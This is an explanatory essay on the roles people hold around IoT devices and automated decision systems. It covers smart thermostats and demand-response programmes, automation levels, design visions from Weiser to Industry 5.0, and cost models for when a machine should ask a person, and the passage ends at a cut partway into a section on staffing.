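# Human Roles in the Internet of Things and Automated Decision Systems

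## What these systems are and where a person can stand in them

The Internet of Things (IoT) consists of physical objects that carry sensors and software and exchange data over a network. Many also have actuators, such as valves, motors, locks or heaters, that change something physical. Thermostats and smart speakers are familiar examples of IoT devices. The largest uses are in business and industry, where companies track vehicles, monitor machines and run buildings. An automated decision system is software that turns data into a decision and either carries it out by default or largely settles it. Some of these systems are outside the IoT, such as a program that ranks loan applicants without using sensors or actuators. A bathroom scale that sends a weight to a phone is part of the IoT but makes no decisions. Where the two overlap, software reads sensors, makes a choice and changes something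 in the physical world, often many times an hour and with nobody watching.

The role left for people around such a system depends on whether one means agency, oversight or participation. Agency is a person's ability to decide matters that affect them and to make the decision take effect. Oversight means watching a system with the knowledge, time and power to correct it. Participation is a share in deciding what a system is for, what rules it follows and whether anyone uses it. A person can have one of these without the others. For example, a night operator may oversee the heating of an office block but have no say in its temperature policy, while the tenants who voted on the policy have no means of correcting a fault.

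### One loop, three thermostats

Engineers describe such systems in terms of a control loop, a repeated cycle of sensing, deciding, acting and sensing the result. The textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* illustrates this with a household furnace. A person chooses a desired temperature, the setpoint. The thermostat contains a sensor that measures the room temperature and a controller that compares it with the setpoint. If the room is too cold, the controller opens the gas valve, and the furnace (the actuator) heats the house faster than heat escapes. The furnace shuts off when the temperature rises slightly above the setpoint and starts again when it falls slightly below. In the chapter's example, it is 50°F outside and the setpoint rises from 55°F to 65°F at six in the morning. The room then warms up and stays near 65°F without further human attention.

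Feedback is what makes that inattention possible, and the same chapter has a calculation of how much it achieves, for a simplified car. With the throttle fixed for 65 mph on a level road, a 1% slope costs 5 mph. Suppose instead that a controller keeps setting the throttle angle to u = 10(r − y), where r is the desired speed and y the measured one. The speed then works out at y = (100r − 5w)/101, with w the slope in percent, and the same slope costs about 0.05 mph. (The car also runs about 1% slow on the level, which a designer can cancel by raising r slightly.)

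The loop can hold steady only what its sensor measures. If the thermostat is in a living room with a roaring fire, someone in the study can be cold while the reading stays at 68°F. With a plain thermostat, whoever turns the dial sets the goal, the sensor supplies the data, and the controller decides when to burn gas. Anyone within reach can override the controller, that is, replace its decision with their own, by turning the dial again. The result affects the whole household's comfort and gas bill, but it affects the person in the study most.

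A learning thermostat takes over part of setting the goal. According to Google's *How manually changing the Nest thermostat schedule affects Auto-Schedule*, the software on earlier models of its Nest thermostat uses only temperatures that a person has set at least once. When someone makes similar adjustments a couple of days in a row, the software works out whether to repeat them daily, on weekdays or on one day of the week. The fourth-generation model can also shift sleep temperatures and add energy-saving ones based on the phone's location or a motion sensor, according to Google's *Use Smart Schedule on your Nest Learning Thermostat (4th gen)*. A resident who stays out late with the phone thus contributes to the schedule without deciding to.

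Google offers three settings for this feature. On "Automatic", the software changes the schedule and notifies the user; on "Suggestions", it proposes a change that the user can accept or reject; on "Off", it leaves the schedule alone. The household still lives with the result and can override it, but the software now also uses each override as data for the next schedule. It has become harder to say who set the goal, because the number on the display depends on both the examples the residents supplied and the method Google's engineers wrote for generalising from them.

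The electricity company can also enter the loop through demand response, a programme in which households use less electricity at peak times in return for payment or lower prices. Utilities want this to help the grid. Xcel Energy, for instance, plans to meet part of a projected shortage of generating capacity this way, according to *Electricity Demand Response* (O'Connor, 2026), a brief for Colorado's legislature. Google offers its version, Rush Hour Rewards, with Renew Home, which now trades as Everyday Electric, according to *Smart thermostat aggregator rebrands, launches ‘whole-home’ virtual power plant* (Martucci, 2026).

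Google's *How Nest thermostats work with Rush Hour Rewards* describes how the program handles peaks in energy demand. The energy company predicts a peak, usually because of a heat wave or cold snap, and schedules an event. A notice appears on the thermostat and in the app the night before a morning event, or at least an hour before an afternoon one. The thermostat may cool the house in advance. During the peak it switches the cooling off at intervals, and afterwards it returns to its normal schedule.

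Several organisations can now be involved in adjusting a home thermostat. Under Google's agreement with customers of the utility DTE Energy, the utility notifies Google of an event and Google's servers change the setpoint. A contractor, EnergyHub, manages the programme for DTE. Across all its programmes, EnergyHub handled more than 1.8 million devices in January 2026, according to *Let's dig a little deeper into virtual power plants (VPPs)* (Roberts, 2026). The utility sets the goal of lowering peak demand and decides when to call an event, while software determines how each home's thermostat responds. The limits vary by programme. In Renew Home's *San Jose Clean Energy* terms, the adjustment is at most 4°F and events fall between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m., except for "critical" events, which can happen at any hour. The data come from the grid and the home, and Google may pass on temperature and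 humidity readings, setpoints and running times. One account holder accepts the terms for everybody at the address, and thermostats installed there later are enrolled automatically. Whoever is at home bears the discomfort, while any payment comes from the utility and the customer releases Google from liability.

The DTE customer can override the setting at any time with the dial or the app, but other contracts differ. In its *TempWise Pilot Program FAQ*, Seattle City Light promises never to override a customer's decision to opt out of an event. Efficiency Works (2026) reserves the right to remove participants who fall short of minimum participation, which presumably can include those who override often. In Colorado in August 2022, thousands of Xcel customers found that they could not change the setpoint on their thermostats on a day above 90°F, and saw a message about an energy emergency,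 as Cronin reported in *On a Hot Day, Utility Takes Control of Thermostats* (2022). Xcel's programme, which had 22,190 participants in the state, normally allowed people to opt out, but the company made an exception for system emergencies, according to Latin Post's *Colorado Residents Got Thermostats Locked at 78 Degrees* (2022).

### Stages and levels of automation

A designer can automate some parts of a decision and leave others to people. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A plain thermostat automates all four stages of deciding whether the furnace should be on, but none of deciding what the temperature should be. When set to "Suggestions", the Nest also gathers and analyses data for the temperature decision and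 proposes an answer, but the user still chooses. Calling a device "automated" is therefore not very informative unless one also names the decision and the stage.

Each stage can also be more or less automated. Parasuraman and colleagues rate this on a ten-point scale from earlier work by Sheridan and William Verplank. At level 1 the computer offers no help, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. The middle levels matter most for people who work or live with these systems. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts, and at level 7 it acts and then informs the person. "Suggestions" is at level 5 and "Automatic" is at about level 7. A Rush Hour event fits no single level, because the customer is told beforehand and can still undo it halfway through.

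### Where people stand

Levels rank the machine's share of the work and leave out many of the people around it. At least eight positions recur.

| Position | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data source | Supplies data, knowingly or not | A resident who walks past the motion sensor |
| Approver in the loop | Gives a consent without which the decision cannot take effect | A user who accepts a suggested schedule |
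| Supervisor on the loop | Watches a system that acts without them, and can step in | An operator at the dashboard of a robot fleet |
| Policy-setter above the loop | Sets goals and limits and reviews overall results, but not single decisions | A utility manager who caps adjustments at 4°F |
| Author of rules | Writes the conditions under which the system acts | An engineer who defines what counts as a repeated pattern |
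| Handler of exceptions | Settles cases that the machine passes on because it cannot or may not settle them | A worker who reads a parcel label that a scanner could not |
| Affected person | Lives with the result, with or without any influence on it | The person in the cold study |
| Citizen | Has a say in whether and on what terms such systems operate | A voter in a state that regulates demand response |

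The citizen's role is easy to overlook because it lies outside the device. In January 2026 New Jersey's governor, Mikie Sherrill, ordered the state's Board of Public Utilities to develop a virtual power plant, a large set of customers' devices that software coordinates as one power station. The resulting opt-in programme for thermostats, batteries, car chargers and water heaters is due to begin in October 2027, according to T&D World's *New Jersey Joins Growing VPP Movement in PJM Region*. Residents had a part in that mainly through the officials they elect. Households have a more direct role in a California project, where some 200 of them are to help plan such programmes around their own needs, as Canary Media's *What kind of virtual power plant would you choose?* reports.

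In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) argue that the difference between being "in" the loop and "on" the loop is causal. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without their contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions when they do nothing, but they can prevent, change or override those decisions. Baum and Laux compare the first person to a gate and the second to a switch. The step from level 5 to level 6 on the ten-level scale changes the person's role from gate to switch. A Nest owner makes the same change by moving a menu setting from "Suggestions" to "Automatic".

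A person may watch the system and deliberately leave it alone. If the rules require that person's sign-off, Baum and Laux count them as a gate, however routine the signature. If they don't, the watching makes no difference to that particular output, but it still has value because the person would have stopped a faulty one.

Baum and Laux also divide correction by its timing. An operator can step in while the system runs, or review its logs later and change how it will behave. Someone can also set limits in advance and revise them based on results, which comes closest to the position above the loop. For example, emergency braking in a self-driving car happens too fast for anyone to correct, but a person may still be able to adjust the distance at which it triggers. Baum and Laux require that such a choice stay open to revision during the system's life, and otherwise class it as ordinary design.

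The scheme's weak point, as Baum and Laux acknowledge, is that a person's role depends on what one counts as "the decision". The same driver may be a gate for lane changes and a switch for the choice of route. A household in a demand response programme is a gate for enrolment, since nothing happens until the account holder signs. For each later event it is a switch, and in Xcel's emergency it was neither. A company could truthfully describe all these customers as "in the loop" by pointing to the sign-up form, so it is always useful to ask which decision the description refers to.

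A person's causal position also doesn't determine whether they can do the job. If someone must click "approve" on every case and does so without looking, each case depends on their click, but they aren't overseeing anything. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene to reduce its risks. They divide it into at least three layers: correcting single outputs in real time; looking for patterns across many outputs and redesigning or retraining the system; and enforcing laws and contracts. They warn against making a person responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to prevent it.

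Even a well-placed person may lack an independent view. Baum and Laux contrast a warehouse operator who judges a robot fleet from camera feeds and their own knowledge of logistics with a clinician who has come to judge danger by an alarm system's predictions. Both are on the loop, but the clinician is more likely to miss what the system misses. Combining the roles of approver and overseer in one person carries a similar risk of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to miss what it misses, despite evidence against it. Baum and Laux propose a second overseer elsewhere in the organisation, or a design that reveals disagreements.

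Ivanov (2022), in *Automated decision-making*, would leave people out of the loop for quick, frequent, standardised decisions in which an error does little harm, and would involve them in complex and uncertain decisions with serious ethical stakes. This is a sensible first division, but for the harder cases Ivanov recommends a person "in the loop" or "on the loop", so designers still have to choose between requiring a person's approval before the system acts and giving a person the power to stop it. The law has its own tests for what counts as human involvement.

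There are several kinds of evidence on how people fare in these positions. Designers' texts record the role they meant people to have, which may differ from the role people got. Formal models are used to work out, from stated assumptions, when a machine should ask a person, and the results are only as good as the assumptions about that person. In the laboratory, researchers can change one feature of a system and measure the effect on its supervisors, usually in a short, low-stakes task. Field experiments make such comparisons in real homes, shops and warehouses, though each result is specific to a product and place. Interviews and observation show what people do with a system over months, including work its makers never planned for, but rarely establish causes. Case histories of participation can prove that users or citizens changed a system, but not how often this happens. Accident investigations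 reconstruct in detail why someone could not take control, but give no failure rate because they start from failures. Statutes and judgments set out what organisations owe people, and other evidence is needed to establish whether people receive it.

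## What designers of connected systems have written about people

Engineers described rooms full of networked computers long before such rooms existed, and several wrote about what people would do there. They agreed that there would soon be more computers than anyone could pay attention to, but disagreed about what that meant for the people.

### Computers that recede

In *The Computer for the 21st Century* (1991), Mark Weiser of Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) proposed that computers should disappear from people's attention, as electric motors had. A factory around 1900 had one engine that drove all its machines through shafts and pulleys. A typical car in 1991 had 22 motors and 25 solenoids, and its driver had no reason to notice any of them. Weiser expected the same of the hundreds of computers he wanted in every room. He argued that people stop noticing what they have learned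 well, which frees them to think about something else.

Weiser illustrated the idea with a day in the life of a woman called Sal. Her alarm clock senses that she is rolling over in bed and asks "coffee?", and she mumbles "yes". The clock recognizes only "yes" and "no". Sal is first a data source and then an approver. She also sets a rule, since on her first day at work she programmed a light to tell her when there is fresh coffee. In most of the story, though, the computers inform Sal and she acts. Weiser mentions thermostats and ovens but says his group concentrated on devices that transmit and display information, so he has little on machines that change things unasked. One remark in a passage on operating systems does apply to them. He notes that nobody will ever be able to shut off everything in the room at once. This means a resident has no master switch, though Weiser raises it only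 as a reason to write software that can accept new parts while running.

Mark Weiser's main worry was privacy. He wrote that networked sensors in every room could "make totalitarianism up to now seem like sheerest anarchy", and he recommended encryption, pseudonyms and systems that nobody could break into without leaving traces. These measures protect people as sources of data, but they don't help anyone correct a wrong decision.

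Weiser and Brown (1996), in *The Coming Age of Calm Technology*, tried to explain how people could ignore the many computers around them and still be "serene and in control". They distinguish the centre of a person's attention from its periphery, which is whatever the person is attuned to without attending to it. A driver doesn't listen to the engine but notices at once when it sounds wrong. Calm technology moves easily between periphery and centre, so people can keep track of more things and take charge of one when necessary. Their examples include a string in an office hallway that moves with network traffic, and a window between an office and a corridor that lets passers-by see whether someone is busy without interrupting. They insist that the individual, not the environment, should control what moves to the centre.

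Weiser and Brown's account of oversight works only if people can notice faults. A failing engine makes a noise, but a sensor stuck at a plausible reading gives no such warning, so a designer has to decide in advance which faults should produce a signal. Weiser and Brown's worked examples are all devices that inform people, and the two report no trials of whether people notice what matters.

Kevin Ashton, who is fairly sure he coined the phrase "Internet of Things" for a 1999 presentation at Procter & Gamble, complained that people are bad at entering data. In *That 'Internet of Things' Thing* (RFID Journal, 2009), he points out that people had typed, photographed, recorded or scanned nearly all of the roughly 50 petabytes then on the internet. Because people have limited time, attention and accuracy, computers held much more information about ideas than about physical things. He wanted computers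 to gather their own data through sensors and RFID, which identifies objects by radio tags, so that companies would know which goods to repair, replace or recall. Ashton argues only for automating the gathering of information and doesn't discuss who would then decide on a recall.

### People above the loop

In *Proactive Computing* (2000), David Tennenhouse proposed taking people out of many control loops entirely. He was director of research at Intel and had run the information technology office of DARPA, the US defence research agency. He argued that computer science had spent 40 years on interactive computing, which deliberately puts a person in the loop and runs at that person's pace. He wanted the field to turn to "proactive" systems, which would sense and change their surroundings, respond faster than people can, and leave people "above the loop".

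By Tennenhouse's figures, manufacturers would ship more than eight billion processors in 2000, but only about 2% would go into that year's roughly 150 million laptops, desktops and servers. Most of the rest would go into vehicles, robots and other equipment. Once networks reached these embedded processors, there would be hundreds or thousands of connected computers for each person, and perhaps millions of software agents, too many for anyone to track individually.

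A person who checked a thousand devices for ten seconds each would need almost three hours for one round. This supports Tennenhouse, but only as an argument against watching every device. A person could still handle the few cases that need judgment if something picked them out. His closest proposal is that people query their surroundings like a database and receive an answer assembled from many sensors, which helps only those who already know what to ask.

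Tennenhouse's second argument is that some systems respond faster than people can. Antilock brakes, for example, respond to a skid sooner than a driver could. He concludes that such systems require people to move into "supervisory and policy-making roles".

However, speed affects these two roles differently. A system that acts too fast for a person to approve each action, such as a self-driving car's emergency braking, is also too fast for a supervisor to stop one, so people are mostly left to set policy. But many connected devices are slow. A house takes a long time to warm up, so speed is no reason to exclude its residents from decisions about heating.

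Some of Tennenhouse's technical proposals would help people above the loop. He suggests controllers that only keep a system within broad bounds known to be safe and leave the details to statistical methods. A policy-setter could choose those bounds, though Tennenhouse doesn't say who should. He also wants records that trace processed data back to the original sensor reading. Anyone investigating a fault would need these records.

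Other proposals would make supervision harder. A background process would create replacement controllers and switch to them while the system ran. A sensor could send out code that gave new tasks to other sensors, or even to the servers that would normally command it. The system could then change its rules and chain of command during a supervisor's shift. Tennenhouse also wanted less human involvement in writing software, perhaps by generating it directly from specifications, which would leave less work for the people who write the rules.

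He acknowledges that some remotely supervised vehicles of the time needed more human participation than vehicles with a driver on board. He asks how people should deal with systems that respond faster than they do, and how supervising thousands of computers differs from using one. He leaves both questions to future research, although the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had argued in 1983 that automation can leave its supervisors with the hardest tasks and too little practice. Near the end, he writes that delegation, safety and accountability are beyond the article's scope. That is a fair limit for an eight-page research agenda, but it means he proposes a new role for people without working out what they would need to perform it or who would be accountable for failures.

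### People as parts of the system

In 2014, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly suggested the name "Internet of Things and Humans" because he thought the field's existing name left people out. He points out that people can do several of the jobs in an IoT application, including those of sensors and actuators. In the ride service Uber, phones report where passengers and drivers are, software matches them, and the driver serves as the actuator. O'Reilly counts this as an early form of IoT system, since anyone would call it one if a self-driving car replaced the driver. Customers of the storage company Makespace help with the sensing by photographing what is in their boxes. Cargosense monitors medical shipments, but its software can't adjust conditions in transit, so people use its readings to decide whether the cargo is acceptable.

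O'Reilly also distinguishes explicit input, such as turning down a thermostat, from implicit input, such as leaving the house so that the thermostat detects the absence. He calls both "instructions". That word seems too strong for implicit input, since someone who leaves the house doesn't necessarily mean to change the heating.

O'Reilly's scheme includes work that Tennenhouse's leaves out, but it doesn't cover how much power the workers have. It classes a driver as an actuator whether or not the driver can refuse a trip or find out how the software set the fare. O'Reilly also treats much of this work as temporary. He calls such products a "halfway house" on the way to fully autonomous devices and says that actuators may be other humans "for now". Designers who expect to replace drivers have little reason to design the drivers' jobs well.

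Engineers have also tried to include people in the mathematics of control. Petrov, Mikhaylov and colleagues (2017), in *When IoT Keeps People in the Loop*, complain that IoT systems still treat people as external and unpredictable. They propose that sensors infer people's intentions, physical condition and even emotions, and feed these to the controller. For instance, the system might advise a squad leader to give a break to a worker whose blood pressure has risen. They call this "human-in-the-loop", but the worker in that example only supplies data and does not approve any decision.

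Petrov and colleagues describe a second arrangement, "user-in-the-loop", in which the system tries to change what people do. It uses suggestions, incentives or even penalties to encourage them to move to a less congested place or use less data at busy times. Demand response programmes do much the same with electricity. People can still refuse, but they may lose an incentive or face a penalty that someone else has set.

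To measure the benefits, the researchers simulated one square kilometre of a city modelled on Manhattan, with 2,000 fixed devices such as smart road signs, 3,000 wearable devices and 1,000 vehicles. A device could send its data straight to a base station or, if the signal was better, through a relay on a passing private car. Greater involvement of car owners brought significant gains in signal quality and in the data delivered per unit of energy. The researchers take these gains as support for paying or otherwise rewarding car owners. The simulated drivers travelled at 30 km/h and chose their turns at random. The simulation did not model drivers' views on carrying a relay or measure how the network would benefit people.

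### Computing that engages people

Yvonne Rogers (2006), in *Moving on from Weiser's Vision of Calm Computing*, rejected the aim of making life effortless. She compared Sal, the woman in Weiser's scenario, to a Victorian aristocrat whose servants were supposed to be invisible. Her first objection, a technical one, was that what people do, and why, varies too much for software to predict what they want at a given moment. She cited IBM's BlueEyes project, whose published achievements included a television that turned on when someone looked at it. Someone who was reading and stared into space for a moment could turn it on by mistake. Rogers expected systems that guess people's needs to succeed only in highly constrained settings.

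Her second objection is that, even if the guesses were right, people who leave planning and everyday decisions to their surroundings may become worse at learning, remembering and thinking for themselves. She also asks how designers should choose which activities people keep control of.

Rogers proposed a move "from proactive computing to proactive people". She argued that technology should help people do more of what they already do, and should sometimes surprise or even unsettle them. She preferred limited sets of tools for a particular place and purpose, which teachers, doctors or scientists could assemble without a large team of computer specialists. In the Ambient Wood project, children explored a woodland with devices that played the sounds of biological processes or displayed images of organisms, and afterwards they studied a record of their exploration. Vineyard growers could use sensor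 data to decide when to spray or pick grapes. In these cases the computer supplies information that people can't sense for themselves, and people interpret it.

Rogers reports that evaluations of the learning projects found better understanding and strong engagement. But many of the projects needed a lot of technology, money and researchers' time, and she wonders whether a cardboard box might stimulate a child's imagination just as well. She also doesn't resolve a problem of scale, which is that an hour of engagement with a woodland is valuable, but few people want to be engaged by each of the hundreds of devices in a building. Her approach suits activities that people care about doing, while Tennenhouse's numbers mostly cover equipment that people would happily ignore. Cases in between, such as home heating, are difficult because a household may want to ignore the system on most days and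 control it closely on others.

### What designers write now

In manufacturing, the current term for designing around people is "Industry 5.0". Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo (2026), in *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0*, reviewed a core set of 39 papers on it and found that production planning still mostly treats workers as standard resources that work at a fixed rate. Researchers can now estimate physical fatigue from wearable sensors, and in one case did so for 43 workers in a real manufacturing environment, but the estimates rarely affect anyone's schedule. The review found no validated system that uses live sensor data about workers to schedule their work and also lets them respond to the schedule. It covered only peer-reviewed research, so it could have missed a system that a company uses but hasn't described publicly.

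Pereira and colleagues call a worker's ability to override or negotiate decisions a core requirement of Industry 5.0. They argue that stating a system's uncertainty is useless if the operator has no authority to act on it. One controller they discuss allows human override but uses data only about machines and workpieces. Their proposed design has four layers, which sense the worker's condition, decide on a change, explain it and collect feedback. It includes an override before a decision takes effect and consultation before installation.

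Some designers also imagine a humanoid robot that shows a worker how to adjust a bench and then monitors whether the worker complies. That would be hard to combine with a right to negotiate, unless the worker could also tell the robot that the adjustment was wrong.

Designers are now building home assistants on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. According to *SmartBench* (2026), people expect such an assistant to carry out commands, detect anomalies and learn users' behaviour so it can make personal suggestions. Language models have weakened Rogers's technical objection, because they can interpret vague requests that earlier systems couldn't. Developers now face her question about which decisions to leave to people when they write the model's instructions.

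*SMH-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for home assistants, instructs the assistant to act at once if the context points to a single device, function and setting. If a request has several reasonable interpretations or lacks something essential, the assistant should reply with one clarifying sentence. It must not apply a command to the whole home unless the user says so. These instructions give the resident a say when a request is ambiguous, but a rule about ambiguity alone would let through a request that is clear but dangerous, such as one to unlock the front door at night.

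*HAS-Bench* (2026), a general test of AI agents that work with people, uses risk instead. In one setting, the agent must refer medium- and high-risk actions to a person. A stricter setting lowers the threshold and tells the agent to give high priority to unsolicited advice. In the fully autonomous setting, the agent has no way to consult anyone and doesn't receive a list of available people. A few lines of configuration can therefore determine whether the same software requires a person's approval or leaves people out entirely.

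Designers also disagree about how much an assistant should rely on what a resident said or did in the past. *SMH-Bench* treats long-term memory only as a clue to what the user means. *Trust Your Memory* (2026) makes memory the main basis for controlling devices and tests whether a model can use it to produce the commands the user would want. Relying on memory could save residents from repeating their preferences every evening. But a remark from last winter could also set tonight's temperature, so residents need a way to see and correct what the assistant remembers.

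### What experts expected by 2035

The disagreement among designers also appears in Pew Research Center's *The Future of Human Agency* (2023), a large collection of forecasts. Pew and Elon University asked technology developers, researchers, business leaders and activists whether, by 2035, designers would make AI-powered systems that let people easily control most technology-aided decisions relevant to their lives. Of the 540 who responded, 56% said no and 44% said yes.

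These percentages are a poor guide even to what experts in general thought. Pew Research Center emailed more than 10,000 people, who chose whether to respond and could forward the invitation. Of those who gave their location, 73% were in North America, and only 7% of those who named their main field were technology developers or administrators. Pew warns that the results don't represent any wider population. They also date from the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The question was also ambiguous. It was about design, so a respondent could expect a system to have an easy override and still doubt that anyone would use it. Pew describes the 44% as people who "hope or expect" that control will be easy, which combines a wish with a forecast.

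Robert Atkinson, who heads a technology policy institute, argued that people would be able to override most connected systems and wouldn't buy ones that failed to improve their lives. This depends on buyers controlling the override, but Xcel's thermostat customers in Colorado found in 2022 that they didn't. Christopher Savage, a lawyer, raised the related concern that the organisations supplying these systems often have an interest in steering people's decisions.

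In an essay that Pew Research Center published with the results, the futurist Jamais Cascio described people who choose freely from a list without realising how much the system has left off it. He thought the loss would be minor if they could still do something that wasn't on the list. This test is more demanding than checking whether a person clicked "accept". A household that can approve or reject a suggested heating schedule passes only if it can also write its own.

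### The positions that designers leave out

Most of these writers have in mind a user who owns the device or benefits from the service, and they give much less attention to people who merely live with the results. In Weiser's scenario, Sal looks out of her window and sees electronic trails of her neighbours' movements that morning, which make her feel "cozy". Weiser says that privacy conventions rule out video but doesn't say whether a neighbour can refuse to leave a trail. Rogers describes a care home where researchers fitted badges to residents and load sensors to their beds. The bed sensors tracked changes in weight, but they could also reveal restless sleep or a second person in the bed. Staff and relatives might find such data useful, but the resident would have the most to lose from it.

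The people who keep systems working are also mostly missing from the early visions. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes open-source smart homes where residents have to click through device histories and decipher error logs to find out what has failed. The proposed remedy is to give a language model much of that work. This would probably save residents a lot of trouble, but they would then depend on one automated system to explain another's faults.

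Participation is rarer still. A design researcher who attended several industry events reported in STBY's *Internet of Things* that speakers talked mainly about connecting things to one another and to money, and that "value" usually meant the cost of moving data. Two of the designs here go furthest towards participation. Pereira and colleagues propose a consultation step for factories, and Rogers wants the inhabitants of a connected place to help control how it is set up, changed and dismantled. Neither design covers what should happen if the people consulted don't want the system at all.

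## Formal models of when a machine should ask a person

An instruction such as "ask a person about risky actions" leaves open how risky an action must be before the machine asks. Researchers have tried to calculate this threshold by assigning numbers to the harm from each kind of mistake and to the value of the person's time. These numbers are often guesses, but the calculation shows which of them affect the result.

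### The threshold rule

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) derived a rule for when Lookout, a Microsoft program that helped people schedule meetings, should ask its user. Lookout read each email the user opened and estimated the probability that they wanted to make an appointment. Based on that estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in its best guess.

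Let p be the probability that the action is needed. Horvitz assigns a utility to each combination of action and need, but losses are simpler to work with. Let W be the loss from acting wrongly and M the loss from wrongly doing nothing. Acting then has an expected loss of (1 − p)W, and doing nothing has an expected loss of pM, so acting has the lower expected loss when p > W/(W + M). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the machine should act when p is above 50%. If wrongly doing nothing is nine times as bad as acting wrongly, it should act when p is above 10%.

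The machine's third option is to ask a person. Suppose a question always costs q, the delay costs a further d if the action was needed, and the answer is always right. The expected cost of asking is then q + dp. This is lower than the expected cost of doing nothing when p > q/(M − d), and lower than that of acting when p < (W − q)/(W + d). Asking is best when p lies between these two limits.

Horvitz expected the threshold for acting to vary with the situation. It rises when the user is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted action is then more disruptive, and falls when the user is in a hurry, because failing to help then does more harm. Lookout also waited longer before offering help with longer emails, because users wanted time to read. If the user didn't respond to a question, it displayed an apology and disappeared.

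### A leak sensor that can shut off the water

Suppose a sensor under a kitchen sink can close the valve that supplies the home. A needless shut-off costs 50 dollars and a missed leak costs 5,000. If the sensor can't ask anyone, it should close the valve when the probability of a leak, p, exceeds 50/5,050, or about 1%. Just above that threshold, about 99 of every 100 shut-offs would be needless, but closing the valve would still cost less on average than leaving it open.

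Now suppose it can ask the resident. A question costs 5 dollars, and the delay adds 200 dollars of damage if the leak is real. Asking has a lower expected cost than leaving the valve open when p is above 5/4,800, or about 0.1%, and a lower expected cost than closing it when p is below 45/250, or 18%. At p = 5%, the expected cost is 250 dollars for leaving the valve open, 47.50 for closing it and 15 for asking.

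This assumes that the resident is always right. If they are wrong with probability e, whether or not there is a leak, the expected cost of asking becomes 5 + p[200(1 − e) + 5,000e] + 50e(1 − p). Errors and delays both narrow the band.

| The resident's answers | Asking is best when p is between |
|---|---|
| Always right, delay costs 200 dollars | 0.10% and 18% |
| Wrong 5% of the time | 0.16% and 8.7% |
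| Wrong 20% of the time | 0.39% and 2.9% |
| Always right, but delay costs 1,000 dollars | 0.13% and 4.3% |
| Wrong 5% of the time, and delay costs 1,000 dollars | 0.20% and 3.4% |

The band disappears when the resident is wrong about 44% of the time, or when the delay costs about $4,500. Missed leaks lower the band's upper limit more than false alarms do. A resident who misses 5% of real leaks but never raises a false alarm lowers it to 9.2%, while one who raises false alarms at the same rate but never misses a leak lowers it only to 17.2%. Designers who want better answers should therefore focus mainly on helping people recognise real leaks.

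Residents may also fail to answer, in which case the system follows its default. If 30% of questions go unanswered and the valve closes when nobody replies, asking is best between about 0.4% and 13%. If the valve stays open instead, the upper limit drops to 2.7%. Asking is therefore worthwhile over a much wider range when the default leads to the less serious mistake.

All these calculations need a good estimate of p, and the lower limit requires the software to distinguish a chance of one in two thousand from one in five hundred. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to assistants built on language models in *Value of Information*. For each possible question, the assistant considers the likely answers and how much each would improve its final decision. It asks only if the expected improvement exceeds a set penalty for asking. This method matched or beat the best hand-tuned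 alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty. The tasks included guessing animals and diagnosing illnesses. A correct diagnosis earned ten times as many points as a correct animal guess, a difference in stakes that a fixed confidence threshold would have ignored. But the researchers chose the penalty, and the probabilities were the language model's own estimates, so an assistant that is overconfident about a leak would close the valve when it should have asked.

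### When many machines share one person

A question may cost 5 dollars in one kitchen, but a company that answers for its customers must also have enough staff to handle all their questions. If a million devices each ask one question every 100 days, the company gets 10,000 questions a day. At three minutes each, they take 500 hours to answer, which is the work of about 63 people answering for eight hours without a break. If residents answer for themselves, a home with 40 such devices gets a question every two and a half days. Residents may tolerate that, but only if most of the questions are worth asking.

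Each new question delays the ones behind it, which matters more when the queue is long. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) includes this delay in a model of a language model that can pass queries to human experts. The best policy is still a threshold, but the threshold depends on the backlog, and the machine has to decide alone once the queue is full. For the leak sensor, a backlog that raised the price of a question from 5 to 25 dollars would narrow the band to between 0.5% and 10%.

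Saketos and colleagues also describe a problem for systems that learn during use. In their model, the machine gets feedback only on the queries it passes to experts. If it overestimates its accuracy on some type of query, it stops passing those queries on and gets no feedback to correct the estimate. Their algorithm therefore uses the lowest accuracy consistent with the evidence until experts have reviewed enough of the machine's answers. The problem is less serious for a leak sensor, because residents are likely to notice a flood that it missed.

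The experts in that model are always right, however many queries they get. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) instead simulates people whose accuracy declines as their cases accumulate, though it leaves out recovery during short breaks. If tiredness raised a person's error rate from 5% to 20%, the leak sensor should stop consulting them above 2.9% instead of 8.7%. A system that ignored fatigue would keep asking between those two thresholds, where the person's answers were no longer worth the wait.

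When several questions are waiting, the order in which the person answers them also matters. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, study AI agents that can ask a person, search records for the missing information or get on with other work. They prove that no priority score based on each task alone always gives the best order. In their example, task A loses 4 units for each period of delay but has a 75% chance of being resolved without the person. Task B loses 1 unit per period and has a 10% chance. If only A and B are waiting, the person should answer A first. But if task C is also waiting and can be resolved only by the person, the person should answer B first, because A will probably be resolved without help, leaving the person free to answer C.

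This is awkward for connected homes, where a thermostat, a door lock and a leak sensor may come from three manufacturers. Each company can rank its own alerts, but the right order depends on the alerts from all three. Wang and colleagues propose a central controller that penalizes each question for the delay it causes to every other waiting task. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, the controller's average cost was within 0.07% of the optimum and 18% to 31% below that of three standard rules. Wang and colleagues assume that the controller knows each search's chance of success and that people always answer correctly.

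Wang and colleagues also show that an agent with other work to do should sometimes ask sooner, because it can do that work while it waits for an answer. Asking few questions therefore does not prove that an agent is well designed.

### Requests that arrive together

The figure of 63 people covers an average day. *Staffing under Taylor's Law* (Hong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method for choosing a safety margin, in which a manager hires enough staff for the expected number of requests plus a multiple of the standard deviation, a measure of how much that number typically varies.

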